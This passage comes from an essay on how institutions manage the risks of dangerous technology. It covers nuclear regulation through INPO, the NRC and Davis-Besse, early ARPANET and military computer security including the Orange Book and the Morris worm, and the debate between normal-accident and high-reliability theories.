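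The secrecy also makes INPO hard to judge. Outsiders don't learn about the dangerous faults its evaluators persuade utilities to fix, and they learn about the ones the evaluators miss only when something breaks.

### Davis-Besse and the charge of capture

Critics also doubt that the regulator is much of a threat. James Riccio, a lawyer with the advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote in the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that many observers thought the industry had captured the NRC. He cited the agency's long delays over generic safety problems, a failing the Kemeny Commission had also found. He thought the industry could not regulate itself and the NRC lacked either the money or the will to regulate it.

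The most serious evidence for this came from Davis-Besse, the plant whose 1977 mishap the NRC had misreported. In March 2002, workers found that leaking cooling water had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a quarter of an inch. According to Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, if the lid had given way, the loss of cooling water could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection of the lid because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor quickly. Workers had reported problems, but little happened.

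All the checks Rees relies on were in place at Davis-Besse. INPO had been evaluating American plants for two decades, and the plant's owner was a member with the same stake in the industry's reputation as the others. The NRC thought the plant one of the safest in its region and had moved inspectors' time elsewhere. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but the agency let it keep running until February. The NRC later fined the owner $5.45 million, then a record, and the plant stayed shut for two years. INPO called the discovery of the leak and corrosion a defining moment for the industry. It wrote a case study for managers at every plant to discuss, and in 2003 it began special visits to look for similar problems.

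Davis-Besse shows a weakness in relying on reputation. Both the NRC and the utilities look hardest at the plants that already worry them, so a plant with good results and bad managers can go unexamined for years. The case does not refute Rees, who never claimed that peers catch everything, and the industry did respond to it.

Lochbaum found other plants where workers feared to report problems or saw managers ignore them, among them Millstone in Connecticut, which the owner had to shut in 1996. In each case, he argues, the owner had all the information it needed but did little until the NRC stepped in. He thinks those interventions worked, which suggests the regulator was not helpless. His list does not show how often INPO got a utility to act before the NRC was involved, because those cases stay private. He worries more about the NRC's own staff. In a 2012 survey, 39 percent of them did not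 believe they could tell their supervisors the truth without fear of reprisal. At the San Onofre plant in California, about 25 percent of the workers the NRC interviewed had expected retaliation for going to the agency, and the NRC had demanded changes there. The questions differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

### Who deserves the credit

The industry's record improved. In the early 1980s, by INPO's figures, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level.

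Nobody can say exactly how much of this INPO achieved. Every utility joined, so there are no non-member plants for comparison. In the same years the NRC required new equipment and focused more on human error, and utilities replaced worn-out parts. Some of the worst plants closed, which raised the industry average. Zion in Illinois shut for good in 1998, after repeated worker complaints, because the owner did not want to pay for repairs. A plant that shuts down less often also sells more electricity, so utilities would have wanted much of the improvement anyway.

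The available scholarship may also lead readers to give INPO more of the credit. Rees wrote a book about INPO, but *Testing the NRC*, a 2019 post on the academic blog Understanding Society, found no full-length study of how well the NRC regulates. The best evidence for INPO's influence may come from the NRC's own staff. GAO reported that NRC officials who went along on INPO's early evaluations thought them more comprehensive than the NRC's special inspections of plant management. In 1982 the NRC cut those inspections from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing the same job.

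In 1984 one of the NRC's remaining inspections of plant management covered Davis-Besse but did not find the faults in its equipment. The next year, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators failed. The NRC then switched to inspections that examined the hardware as well. INPO's evaluations concentrated on how people worked, so a regulator still had to inspect the equipment.

### The NRC since 2025

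The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, is now changing. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Demand for electricity, much of it from the data centers that run AI, had made reactors attractive again. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from Three Mile Island's first reactor, which its owner had closed in 2019 and planned to restart.

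Besides faster licensing, the industry's lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, wanted less oversight of plants. Its *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) proposed closing the NRC's regional offices, ending the mock attacks that test plants' guards, inspecting plants that perform well less often, and reducing or removing resident inspectors at new types of reactor that show a lower risk. It argues that the industry has decades of good results and that the NRC would protect the public better by concentrating on the largest risks. The NRC's ratings offer some support. The American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* reports a recent year in which no reactor was in the worst three of the agency's five categories. But the NRC had also thought well of Davis-Besse, and had moved its inspectors elsewhere because of that.

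In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), one of INPO's executive vice presidents said that its relations with the NRC were the same as before and that the U.S. president's orders had probably made its work more important. INPO has a reason to say so, since a weaker regulator would leave it more to do. But Peach Bottom suggests that a weaker regulator would also make that work harder. INPO's private warnings moved the company's directors to act only after the NRC had closed the plant, and a utility that doubts the NRC will act has less to fear from INPO's president.

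Established utilities now also depend on the safety of startups developing reactors, because an accident at one startup's plant would hurt every INPO member, but some of these startups have not joined. Under a pilot program, some startups are seeking authorization from the Department of Energy instead of an NRC license for their first reactors. The department also promotes nuclear power, so for these reactors one agency again handles both promotion and safety oversight, which Congress separated in 1974. As of January 2026, INPO had not decided what role it would play in the program.

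## ARPANET and military computer security

Utilities have little financial reason to count the harm that an accident would do to a plant's neighbors. A government that pays for a new technology may have a similar blind spot, because it knows what its own agencies need to protect but has less reason to spend money protecting others who may use the technology later. ARPANET is the best evidence for this. While it was growing into the internet, the Defense Department also paid for encryption and secure computers, but little of that work reached the civilian network.

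### A network for people who knew one another

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) wanted researchers at distant sites to share computers and data. In 1968 it hired Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research and consulting firm in Massachusetts, to build the machines that would connect them. These machines split each message into small packets that could take different routes and be reassembled at the destination, so the network could keep working when one machine failed. DARPA's *ARPANET* lists secure communications among the project's original goals, but it describes the threat of machines failing rather than of intruders breaking in.

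The first two ARPANET computers, at UCLA and the Stanford Research Institute, made contact on 29 October 1969, and by 1973 the network had 37 nodes. *Computer Security*, a General Accounting Office (GAO) report (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), explains that ARPA's main job was research, not running a finished service. ARPA left each computer's security to the university or agency that owned it, assuming the owner knew best how much protection the machine needed.

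For some years this worked because few organizations could qualify to connect. David Walden, one of BBN's engineers, said in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* that if someone at one of the sites had misbehaved, others would have pointed it out and the person would have lost their job. The network was therefore protected mainly by the fact that nearly every user had an employer who would hear about any trouble.

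### The warnings of 1970 and 1972

The Defense Department already knew before ARPANET existed that shared computers were vulnerable. According to Yost's *Computer Security, Part 2*, the historian Thomas Misa found that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, was dealing with the problem in the early to mid-1960s. Until then the military had protected classified computing by locking up the whole machine. Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, made this much harder to do.

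In 1967 the Pentagon asked ARPA to organize a task force on computer security. The job went to Robert Taylor, whose office was also planning ARPANET. Lawrence Roberts, who succeeded Taylor and led the network's design, sat on the steering group with officials from the NSA and the CIA. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired the task force, and its findings, published by the Defense Science Board as *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), became known as the Ware report. ARPANET's planners thus had early access to expert advice on the dangers of shared computers.

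The Ware report distinguished closed environments from open ones. In a closed environment, every user has a security clearance, and guards and encryption protect the terminals and the lines between them. In an open environment, some users have no clearance, and nobody protects their terminals or lines. The task force concluded that existing technology could secure a closed system but not an open one. It advised against putting classified information on an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure.

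The task force described several ways to get around a computer's security. Someone with a hidden terminal on the line could intercept a user's sign-off, cancel it and keep working as that user. A programmer could leave a "trap-door" in the software that bypassed the controls. The task force thought software alone could not prevent these attacks, so it also wanted protected lines, cleared staff and a log of every attempt to open a forbidden file. It also wanted a test program that would run like an ordinary user's and keep trying to break the rules. If the test program succeeded, the computer would stop giving information to anyone until someone had assessed the problem.

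The task force expected the problem to spread beyond the military and wanted its report to reach other agencies and industry research groups. Everything in the report was available in a good technical library, but the department classified it as confidential because readers might take it for official policy. DARPA did not lift the classification until October 1975. In a foreword to the reissued report, Ware (1979) wrote that the classification had generally kept it from civilian agencies and industry.

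The Air Force could not simply follow the task force's advice. Its Military Airlift Command ran mostly unclassified flights but sometimes used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions, and it wanted staff without clearances to keep using the computers that scheduled both. The Air Force therefore commissioned a second panel, which produced Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*.

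The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write a program to take over the operating system. Manufacturers had dismissed this threat as unrealistic for their commercial customers, so they had designed their controls to contain accidents. The panel thought that adding protection later could not make such a system secure. The Pentagon had sometimes sent "tiger teams" to break into its own systems, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded. Even if a team had failed, that would not have proved the system secure, because the team could have missed a way in.

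Anderson also criticized ARPA, whose recent projects seemed to follow the researchers' interests rather than a coherent plan. This is a common weakness of state research funding. The state can pay for many good ideas without making anyone responsible for combining them.

### A component that checks every access

The panel's main proposal was the reference monitor, a component that stands between users' programs and the information on the computer. Suppose a clerk without a clearance runs a program that requests the file on a secret flight. The program cannot read the file directly, so its request goes to the monitor, which compares the file's label with the clerk's clearance and denies access.

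The monitor needs three properties. It has to check every access, because an attacker will look for a way around it. It has to protect itself, or an attacker will change it. And it has to be small and simple enough for people to analyze and test completely. The third property was the hardest to achieve, because commercial operating systems were huge, and the Ware report had already said that nobody could test them for every possible condition.

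A monitor also needs a rule for deciding what to allow. Research for the Air Force produced a strict one, which computer scientists call mandatory security. Under this rule, a program run by someone with a secret clearance may not read top secret files. It also may not write to an unclassified file, since a hidden instruction in the program could otherwise copy secrets there for anyone to read. Users can't waive the rule, even for files they created.

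Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had sponsored the panel, then set up a project to rebuild Multics, an advanced time-sharing system, around such a monitor. ARPA and the manufacturer, Honeywell, shared the cost. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, writes that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, so headquarters never fully supported the project. It ended in 1976 while the new system was still in early design.

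### Encryption for those who needed it

The Defense Department did better with communications. Bradley Fidler, a historian of the early internet, told Xconomy that the usual story of trusting researchers is not wrong but leaves out a second project, on encryption. The defense and intelligence agencies could use a network only if it was encrypted. Design work on an encryption system began in 1973, and the system was operating by 1976.

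BBN developed the Private Line Interface with ARPA's money. The device sat between a computer and the network and encrypted whatever the computer sent. A matching device at the other end decrypted it, so the machines in between carried text they could not read. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, thought the computer would not have detected the device, though he was not certain (Cerf (2018), in *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*, an email discussion). ARPA also sponsored the open network and BBN also built it, so an inability to provide encryption does not explain why that network lacked it.

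Officials still doubted that ARPANET's technology was secure enough for military traffic. Crocker (2025), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 69, Issue 11*, recalls that Western Union beat BBN to the contract for Autodin II, a new military network, because of these doubts. Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official who had managed ARPANET, expected Autodin II to fail and commissioned a study, which found that ARPANET's technology could meet the security requirements. Autodin II ran into trouble, and the Pentagon dropped it in 1982 and built its new Defense Data Network on ARPANET technology.

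In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational but unclassified traffic off ARPANET to a separate network, MILNET. Fidler says the military saw the research network's growing size as a security risk, while the GAO auditors say ARPANET had become too heavily used. Both may be true, since more users meant more traffic and more people the military didn't know. Classified traffic went over other networks that were physically separate from both. MILNET users could still reach ARPANET, so the split protected unclassified military computers much less than physical separation protected secrets.

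### Why the civilian network stayed open

The people who built ARPANET usually say that they trusted their users and did not expect the network to last. Alex McKenzie, who worked on it at BBN, thought of it as a prototype: "Surely, another one would come along later that would learn from our mistakes". This explains the choices of 1969 well, but those of 1983 less well. In January of that year every computer on ARPANET had to switch to new protocols, which the internet still uses. The designers could have required some form of authentication then but didn't, even though the network was much bigger and the military was leaving it partly for security reasons.

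At a seminar in Colorado in January 1972, the computer scientist Peter Denning and some others wanted messages to identify their senders, as caller ID does on a telephone. He remembers that most people in the room were against it because they thought people had a right to be anonymous. The seminar was about operating systems and did not decide ARPANET's rules, but it shows that some people argued openly for security and lost. The historian Janet Abbate contrasts the internet's openness with AT&T's telephone network. AT&T had fought for years to stop people attaching even the Hush-A-Phone, a device that fitted on the receiver to give callers some privacy. The internet let anyone attach anything, which Abbate considers an important positive legacy.

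Secrecy may also have contributed. Fidler says classified advances in encryption never came at the right time to influence the civilian network. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) shows that the NSA later sought control of private-sector communications security, from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. In the 1990s the agency also fought over the export of encryption. But secrecy does not explain everything, because the government had published an encryption standard for unclassified use in 1977. According to Keyed In, a newsletter summarizing work by Fidler and Quinn DuPont, the civilians who built the network left encryption out of the core protocols because it added complexity and did not matter much to them.

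Defense users got encryption because the sponsor needed it, while the other users preferred to go without. If ARPA had insisted on encryption for everyone, many of its researchers would probably have objected. When a funder leaves the design to researchers, the design reflects their priorities. Some people in ARPA's own office had read the Ware report, but they do not seem to have overruled the engineers.

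### The Orange Book

The Defense Department did try to improve security for more than its own classified systems. In the late 1970s Walker, who had moved from ARPA to the office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the department's approach. It would publish criteria, test commercial products against them and grade each one, instead of paying contractors to build special systems. Manufacturers would compete for good grades to win government orders, and other customers would get safer computers too. In 1981 the department set up an evaluation center inside the NSA, with Schell as its deputy director, and in 1983 it published the criteria, which became known as the Orange Book.

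The grades ran from D, for a product that met no higher standard, to A1. This table gives the number of successful evaluations at each grade from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also logs each user's actions and clears old data before reusing storage | 32 |
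| B1 | Labels on files and users, with mandatory security | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security policy, and a design structured to enforce it | 6 |
| B3 | A reference monitor small enough to analyze and test | 5 |
| A1 | The same as B3, with a mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The center's staff called B1 "training wheels" because they expected manufacturers to start there and move up. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above. Multics and a Honeywell system that began as part of Schell's canceled project were the only general-purpose operating systems to reach those grades by 1990.

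Lipner thinks the main reason was that few customers wanted such products. In 1990 Digital Equipment canceled its high-security system because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security consulting firm that Walker had founded. The Navy had been the only customer for its reactors, so it could make suppliers do as it asked. The Pentagon was one of many customers for computers, and the others did not care about clearances and labels.

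The strict rule was also awkward in practice. The Naval Research Laboratory tried it in a system for military messages and found it almost unusable. Designers had to exempt certain trusted programs from the rule, but each exemption weakened the guarantee. Ricker, who worked on computer security at MITRE, the nonprofit that helped draft the criteria, recalls in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (2026) that both scientists behind the underlying model disowned its use as a national requirement. They had meant it only as a starting point for reasoning about secure systems.

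Manufacturers and evaluators argued over the lower grades too. The department's own draft had named an IBM product as a typical C2 system, but the product received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear old data from storage. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the system too much, but a competitor's product did so and got a C2. Evaluators also began to demand design documents that the Orange Book did not clearly require for C2 and B1, so companies hired people to write them for the evaluators rather than for their own developers.

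In 1987 a federal policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2-rated systems, and the evaluation center adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy worked because most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, and agencies could hardly buy one without a C2 rating. Features such as access controls and logging are now common, but Lipner is unsure whether the Orange Book deserves the credit. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than the others. In 2014 the evaluation center's American successor decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

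Lipner concludes that the Orange Book appears to have done more harm than good, mostly by diverting effort into features nobody used. He served on Anderson's panel and reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, so he had no obvious reason to be harsh. The state used its purchasing power to obtain what it knew how to specify, which was not what most computer users needed.

### The Morris worm

By late 1988 the internet connected about 60,000 computers on more than 500 networks, and half a million people may have used it. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. He released it from a machine at MIT. It attacked computers running certain versions of the Unix operating system, and it got in by four routes:

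- Sendmail, a program that delivers electronic mail, had a feature for finding faults that let a distant user send it commands. The worm commanded it to make a copy of the worm.
- Fingerd, a program that gives out public information about users, had a flaw that let the worm run on the machine.
- The worm guessed passwords and then acted as the user whose password it had guessed.
- Many computers let users of certain other machines in without a password. Once the worm had entered one computer, it could use this trust to spread quickly through the local network.

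The worm copied itself much faster than Morris expected. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, according to the Lawrence Livermore laboratory's *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet's first cyberattack*. By then the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but also cut them off from news of repairs. Researchers at Berkeley had posted repairs for both software flaws by late Thursday, 3 November, and most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening.

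Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's machines, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO auditors that a few changes would have let it erase them, or alter them unnoticed for weeks.

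The worm reached some MILNET sites and two government laboratories, but no classified systems. This fits the view that the state protects what it needs to, if that means its secrets. Its unclassified computers were as exposed as the universities'. The encryption devices of the 1970s would not have helped much, because they protected messages between computers, and the worm exploited flaws in the computers themselves. Denning's caller ID might have helped people trace the worm, but would not have stopped it from using guessed passwords and trusted machines.

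Hoy and colleagues found in June 1989 that nobody was in charge of the internet as a whole. Five federal agencies paid for research networks on it, and each network ran itself. During the worm attack, users did not know whom to tell. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice on repairs and had no Unix expert to assess it. The people who looked after computers were often researchers doing it part-time, and some sites did not know who their system managers were. University experts did most of the work to stop the worm, and the government played a small role. The auditors thought decentralization had helped the network grow, but that it now needed a central body for security. They recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group of the funding agencies to make policy for the whole internet.

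William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, the DARPA computer scientists who had coordinated the response, proposed a permanent team six days after the attack. On 14 November, DARPA founded the first Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, with five staff and more than a hundred specialists on call. In Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*, Scherlis called the worm the point "when scale overtook trust". He also thought nobody would have trusted a single team for the whole world, and welcomed the hundreds of others that followed, starting with the Energy Department's team at Livermore in February 1989.

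The new team could warn people and coordinate repairs, but it had no authority over anyone. INPO at least had the backing of the insurer and the NRC, whereas a university that ignored the response team lost nothing unless an intruder broke in. In November and December 1988, intruders entered computers at several sites, including Livermore and MITRE, through a flaw in a file-transfer program. Berkeley had sent out a repair in October, but Livermore was still waiting for one supplier's version. MITRE, the Pentagon's adviser on computer security, had installed the repair on many of its machines, but not on the one the intruders found.

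## Whether any organization can prevent accidents

Lapses like MITRE's raise the possibility that the search for a model organization is partly mistaken, because no organization can prevent every accident. Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in one class of technology. Meanwhile, researchers at Berkeley were studying organizations that seemed to run such technology almost without failure.

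### Why small faults combine

Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, that two properties of a system matter most. A system's interactions are complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one step to warm another. A system's coupling is tight if the process cannot pause, has only one workable sequence and has little slack, so that trouble spreads before anyone understands it.

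| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear plants |

Perrow expects that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, two or more small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards. He calls this a system accident, and considers it "normal" because it follows from the system's design, even if it is very rare. A dam is tightly coupled and can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand how, while a university is complex but can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

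He developed the theory from Three Mile Island, where he counted four failures. The pumps stopped, the relief valve stuck open, valves on the backup pumps' lines were closed, and a recently added light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had shut. The light showed only that the valve had lost the power holding it open. Operators could have handled any one of these failures, but together the four let steam form inside the reactor. The steam produced the misleading gauge reading, and the operators were following their training when they cut the emergency flow.

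The light was a safety improvement, which illustrates Perrow's warning that added safeguards can fail and make a system harder to understand. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) give a simpler case in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also make people bolder. *Challenger*'s second O-ring reassured the managers who approved the launch, but the cold weakened both O-rings.

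Perrow also sees a dilemma over who should make decisions. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, but complex interactions require decisions by the operators nearest the fault. He doubts that an organization can do both at once.

Perrow's claim that nobody could have prevented Three Mile Island is less convincing, partly because of evidence in his own *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). After a similar mishap at Davis-Besse in 1977, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, proposed warning every utility with the same equipment. The memo went to the customer service division, whose manager said he had given it to two subordinates. Neither remembered seeing it. Months later a colleague asked the manager about it at the water cooler. He said something like "it's okay, no problem", but the colleague could not tell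 which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning after the Three Mile Island accident, nineteen months after the first memo.

Perrow replies that the warning stood out only in hindsight. The NRC was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and the manager had other work that looked more urgent. That is a fair defense of the manager, but Naval Reactors also receives many reports, most of them trivial, and has engineers who read them. INPO later took on the job of passing such warnings between utilities. An organization can evidently get better at catching warnings, even if it will still miss some.

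### What the Berkeley researchers saw

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began studying organizations that succeeded instead of ones that failed. They chose Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the researchers held a one-day workshop aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organizations decided that they faced the same challenges. The researchers relied on long observation because they did not yet know enough to write useful questionnaires.

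Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed two aircraft carriers under four captains, through training and across the Pacific. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes crews that would be expected to perform badly. Many sailors were about twenty years old, and almost the entire crew changed every forty months. The formal hierarchy was steep, but even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had a duty to stop flights on seeing a danger, without asking permission, and was not punished for being wrong. Roberts later described a general pattern in which hierarchy governs routine work, but in an emergency decisions pass to the people who know most, whatever their rank. If that holds up, it is an answer to Perrow's dilemma.

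High turnover also kept everyone teaching or learning, which the researchers thought protected the ship from complacency. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, they saw the crew have to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment.

The researchers' best evidence on redundancy concerns the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Separate teams set the cables' four engines for the weight of each plane. A setting that is too heavy can tear off the plane's tailhook, and one that is too light can let the plane roll off the deck. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship listen to the settings and can object. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, without a recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. The researchers used the recollections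 of experienced crew to estimate the rate of serious errors across the fleet at about one in a million. The backup is mostly people who know one another's jobs, which may be why it does not confuse anyone the way an extra alarm can.

Roberts admits that most research in this field still starts by choosing organizations that seem reliable, as the *Columbia* investigators did with their three models of good practice. The Berkeley team also studied parts of larger organizations and knew little about how those parts had reached their current standard.

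Dulac and colleagues see a further problem in the choice of cases. In peacetime, a carrier can delay flights without serious consequences, so safety seldom conflicts with the mission. Air traffic controllers keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The Berkeley researchers wrote that their organizations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Shuttle engineers never had such knowledge, and after two decades they still did not fully understand why foam came off the tank. The Berkeley findings may therefore be useful for running a well-understood technology but have limited relevance to an experimental one.

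### Sagan and the bomb

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a harder test in the US military's control of nuclear weapons, where the state owned everything, money was plentiful, discipline was strict and everyone knew what an accident could mean. He took the optimists to believe that, with suitable design and management, "extremely safe operations are possible", as quoted in *A Limit to Safety* (2023) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. That view should have been most likely to hold under these conditions.

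Sagan summarizes his findings in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz, who thought that new nuclear states would look after their weapons because they had every reason to. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific as scheduled. Apparently nobody considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.

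During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide this from senior commanders. On 28 October 1962, air defense headquarters heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack, and officers discovered the mistake only when no explosion occurred in Tampa.

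The military changed none of the procedures behind these incidents, and repeated the same risky operations in a 1973 alert. Sagan explains this by adding politics to Perrow's theory. Leaders prefer to blame operators because it is cheaper than redesigning a system and protects the leaders. Operators who know this stop reporting mistakes. A strong shared culture can make matters worse if members care more about the organization's reputation than about what outsiders or dissenters tell them.

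His best example of a safeguard that created a danger comes from the early warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar's signal went dead, commanders would not know whether the link had failed or Soviet bombs had destroyed the station. They installed sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own confirmation, so it also kept a B-52 bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling overhead. If the bomber had crashed on the base and a weapon had detonated, the radar, the sensors and the aircraft would all have pointed to a Soviet attack. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed near the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

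In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that the problems "were not the product of incompetent organizations" and that the military did better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, so a reader can take the same record as proof of good defenses. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) complain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the debate gives no way to choose between these readings. The details favor Sagan in some cases. At Tampa no safeguard caught the error in time, and at Malmstrom the organization hid its error. In another incident, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear, mistaking it for an intruder, and a faulty alarm sent pilots in Wisconsin running to their aircraft. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them, showing the kind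 of initiative the Berkeley group had admired on carriers.

### The reply from Berkeley

La Porte answered in 1994 with a comment titled *A Strawman Speaks Up*, and he and Rochlin also replied to Perrow. They disputed Sagan's version of their position. They had described how a few organizations performed so well, without promising that others could do the same or that accidents would never happen. One of the three strategies Sagan attributed to them was learning by trial and error. But Rochlin's 1993 criteria describe organizations reluctant to learn their main task that way, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial".

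The reply is mostly right on that point, although the 1987 article describes crews learning by trial and error where to park aircraft on deck. The more modest version of the theory is also harder to test, because if an organization is no longer considered highly reliable once it has an accident, no accident can be evidence against the theory.

Perrow's theory has a similar weakness. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have judged some systems complex and tightly coupled partly from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. His chart also doesn't always match the accident record. Commercial aircraft rank as complex and tightly coupled but seldom crash, while mining ranks low on both and has always been dangerous. The chart also groups all nuclear plants together, and all factories, though their designs differ.

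Leveson and colleagues propose classifying systems by their engineering instead of by industry. Researchers would need to do this before looking at the accident record. They could then compare equally well-run plants of different designs. If Perrow is right, the complex, tightly coupled ones should have more accidents. Among plants of the same design, the Berkeley account predicts that better practices will make a large difference. Both predictions could be true. Perrow thought that a study measuring complexity in chemical plants supported him, but he did not deny that good practice prevents ordinary accidents. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) report in *Reconciliation can lead to better application* that he considered system accidents inevitable whether or not an organization follows high reliability practices.

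A clean record is weak evidence against this. If each naval reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, the Navy would still have about an even chance of completing 7,000 reactor-years without one (0.9999⁷⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50).

### Both theories at NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board consulted experts from both schools and decided neither theory entirely fitted the accident. It thought the Berkeley work described the culture NASA needed, including the belief that serious accidents are preventable. Managers who thought accidents were inevitable might accept risks they could have removed. The board also took from Perrow the warning that extra layers of protection add complexity and are not always the best choice.

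The board found Perrow's dilemma inside the Shuttle program. Mission control's own experts were very good at solving unexpected problems. But the engineers assessing the foam strike had an unclear mandate and little direct connection to the managers in charge, so their expertise could not outweigh the managers' rank.

The board could reform procedures, ground the Shuttle or change who held authority. It chose the third because it thought procedural reforms had critical limits and was committed to continuing human spaceflight. Perrow would have taken grounding more seriously. For systems that could kill hundreds at once, he recommends redesigning them, sharply reducing their scale or abandoning them.

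### Known faults and unforeseen ones

Most of the accidents in the earlier cases involved faults that somebody already knew about. Perrow himself says that *Challenger*, Bhopal and Chernobyl were not system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. Foam strikes had worried some engineers before *Columbia*, and workers at Davis-Besse had reported signs of the leak. Known problems get more chances to reach someone willing to act through an independent office that can refuse a waiver, INPO's visiting evaluators, private letters to the director of Naval Reactors, and a contract that lets the customer see test data. Perrow's theory is no reason to neglect these safeguards, since he thinks ordinary failures vastly outnumber system accidents.

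These measures help less against a combination of faults that nobody has imagined. An engineer cannot refuse to waive a requirement that nobody wrote, and an evaluator mostly looks for what went wrong elsewhere. Time to respond and a fallback are more useful in such cases. Rickover's reactors could absorb disturbances without immediate action by the crew, which is an example of loose coupling. NASA could bring Starliner's astronauts home on a different spacecraft. In 1988 universities could protect themselves from the Morris worm by disconnecting from the network. Each option had a drawback. The submarines were heavier, NASA had to pay a second contractor, and the disconnected universities lost contact with other sites just when those sites had news of repairs.

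Some of the Navy's advantage may also come from the small size of its reactors, and no inspection program can reproduce that part. Perrow says American utilities adopted the naval design and enlarged it to an unsafe size because big plants produced cheaper electricity. He also says Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving, but much less efficient.

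## Whether ownership itself changes safety

The utilities' reactors differ from the Navy's in size, purpose and crew as well as ownership, so comparing their safety records reveals little about the effect of ownership alone. A better test would change only the owner of a group of reactors. Something close to that happened in the United States around 2000.

### Reactors that changed hands

Until the late 1990s, most American reactors belonged to utilities, and state commissions set the utilities' prices high enough to cover their costs and a return on their investment. Then many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on the market price of power. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money.

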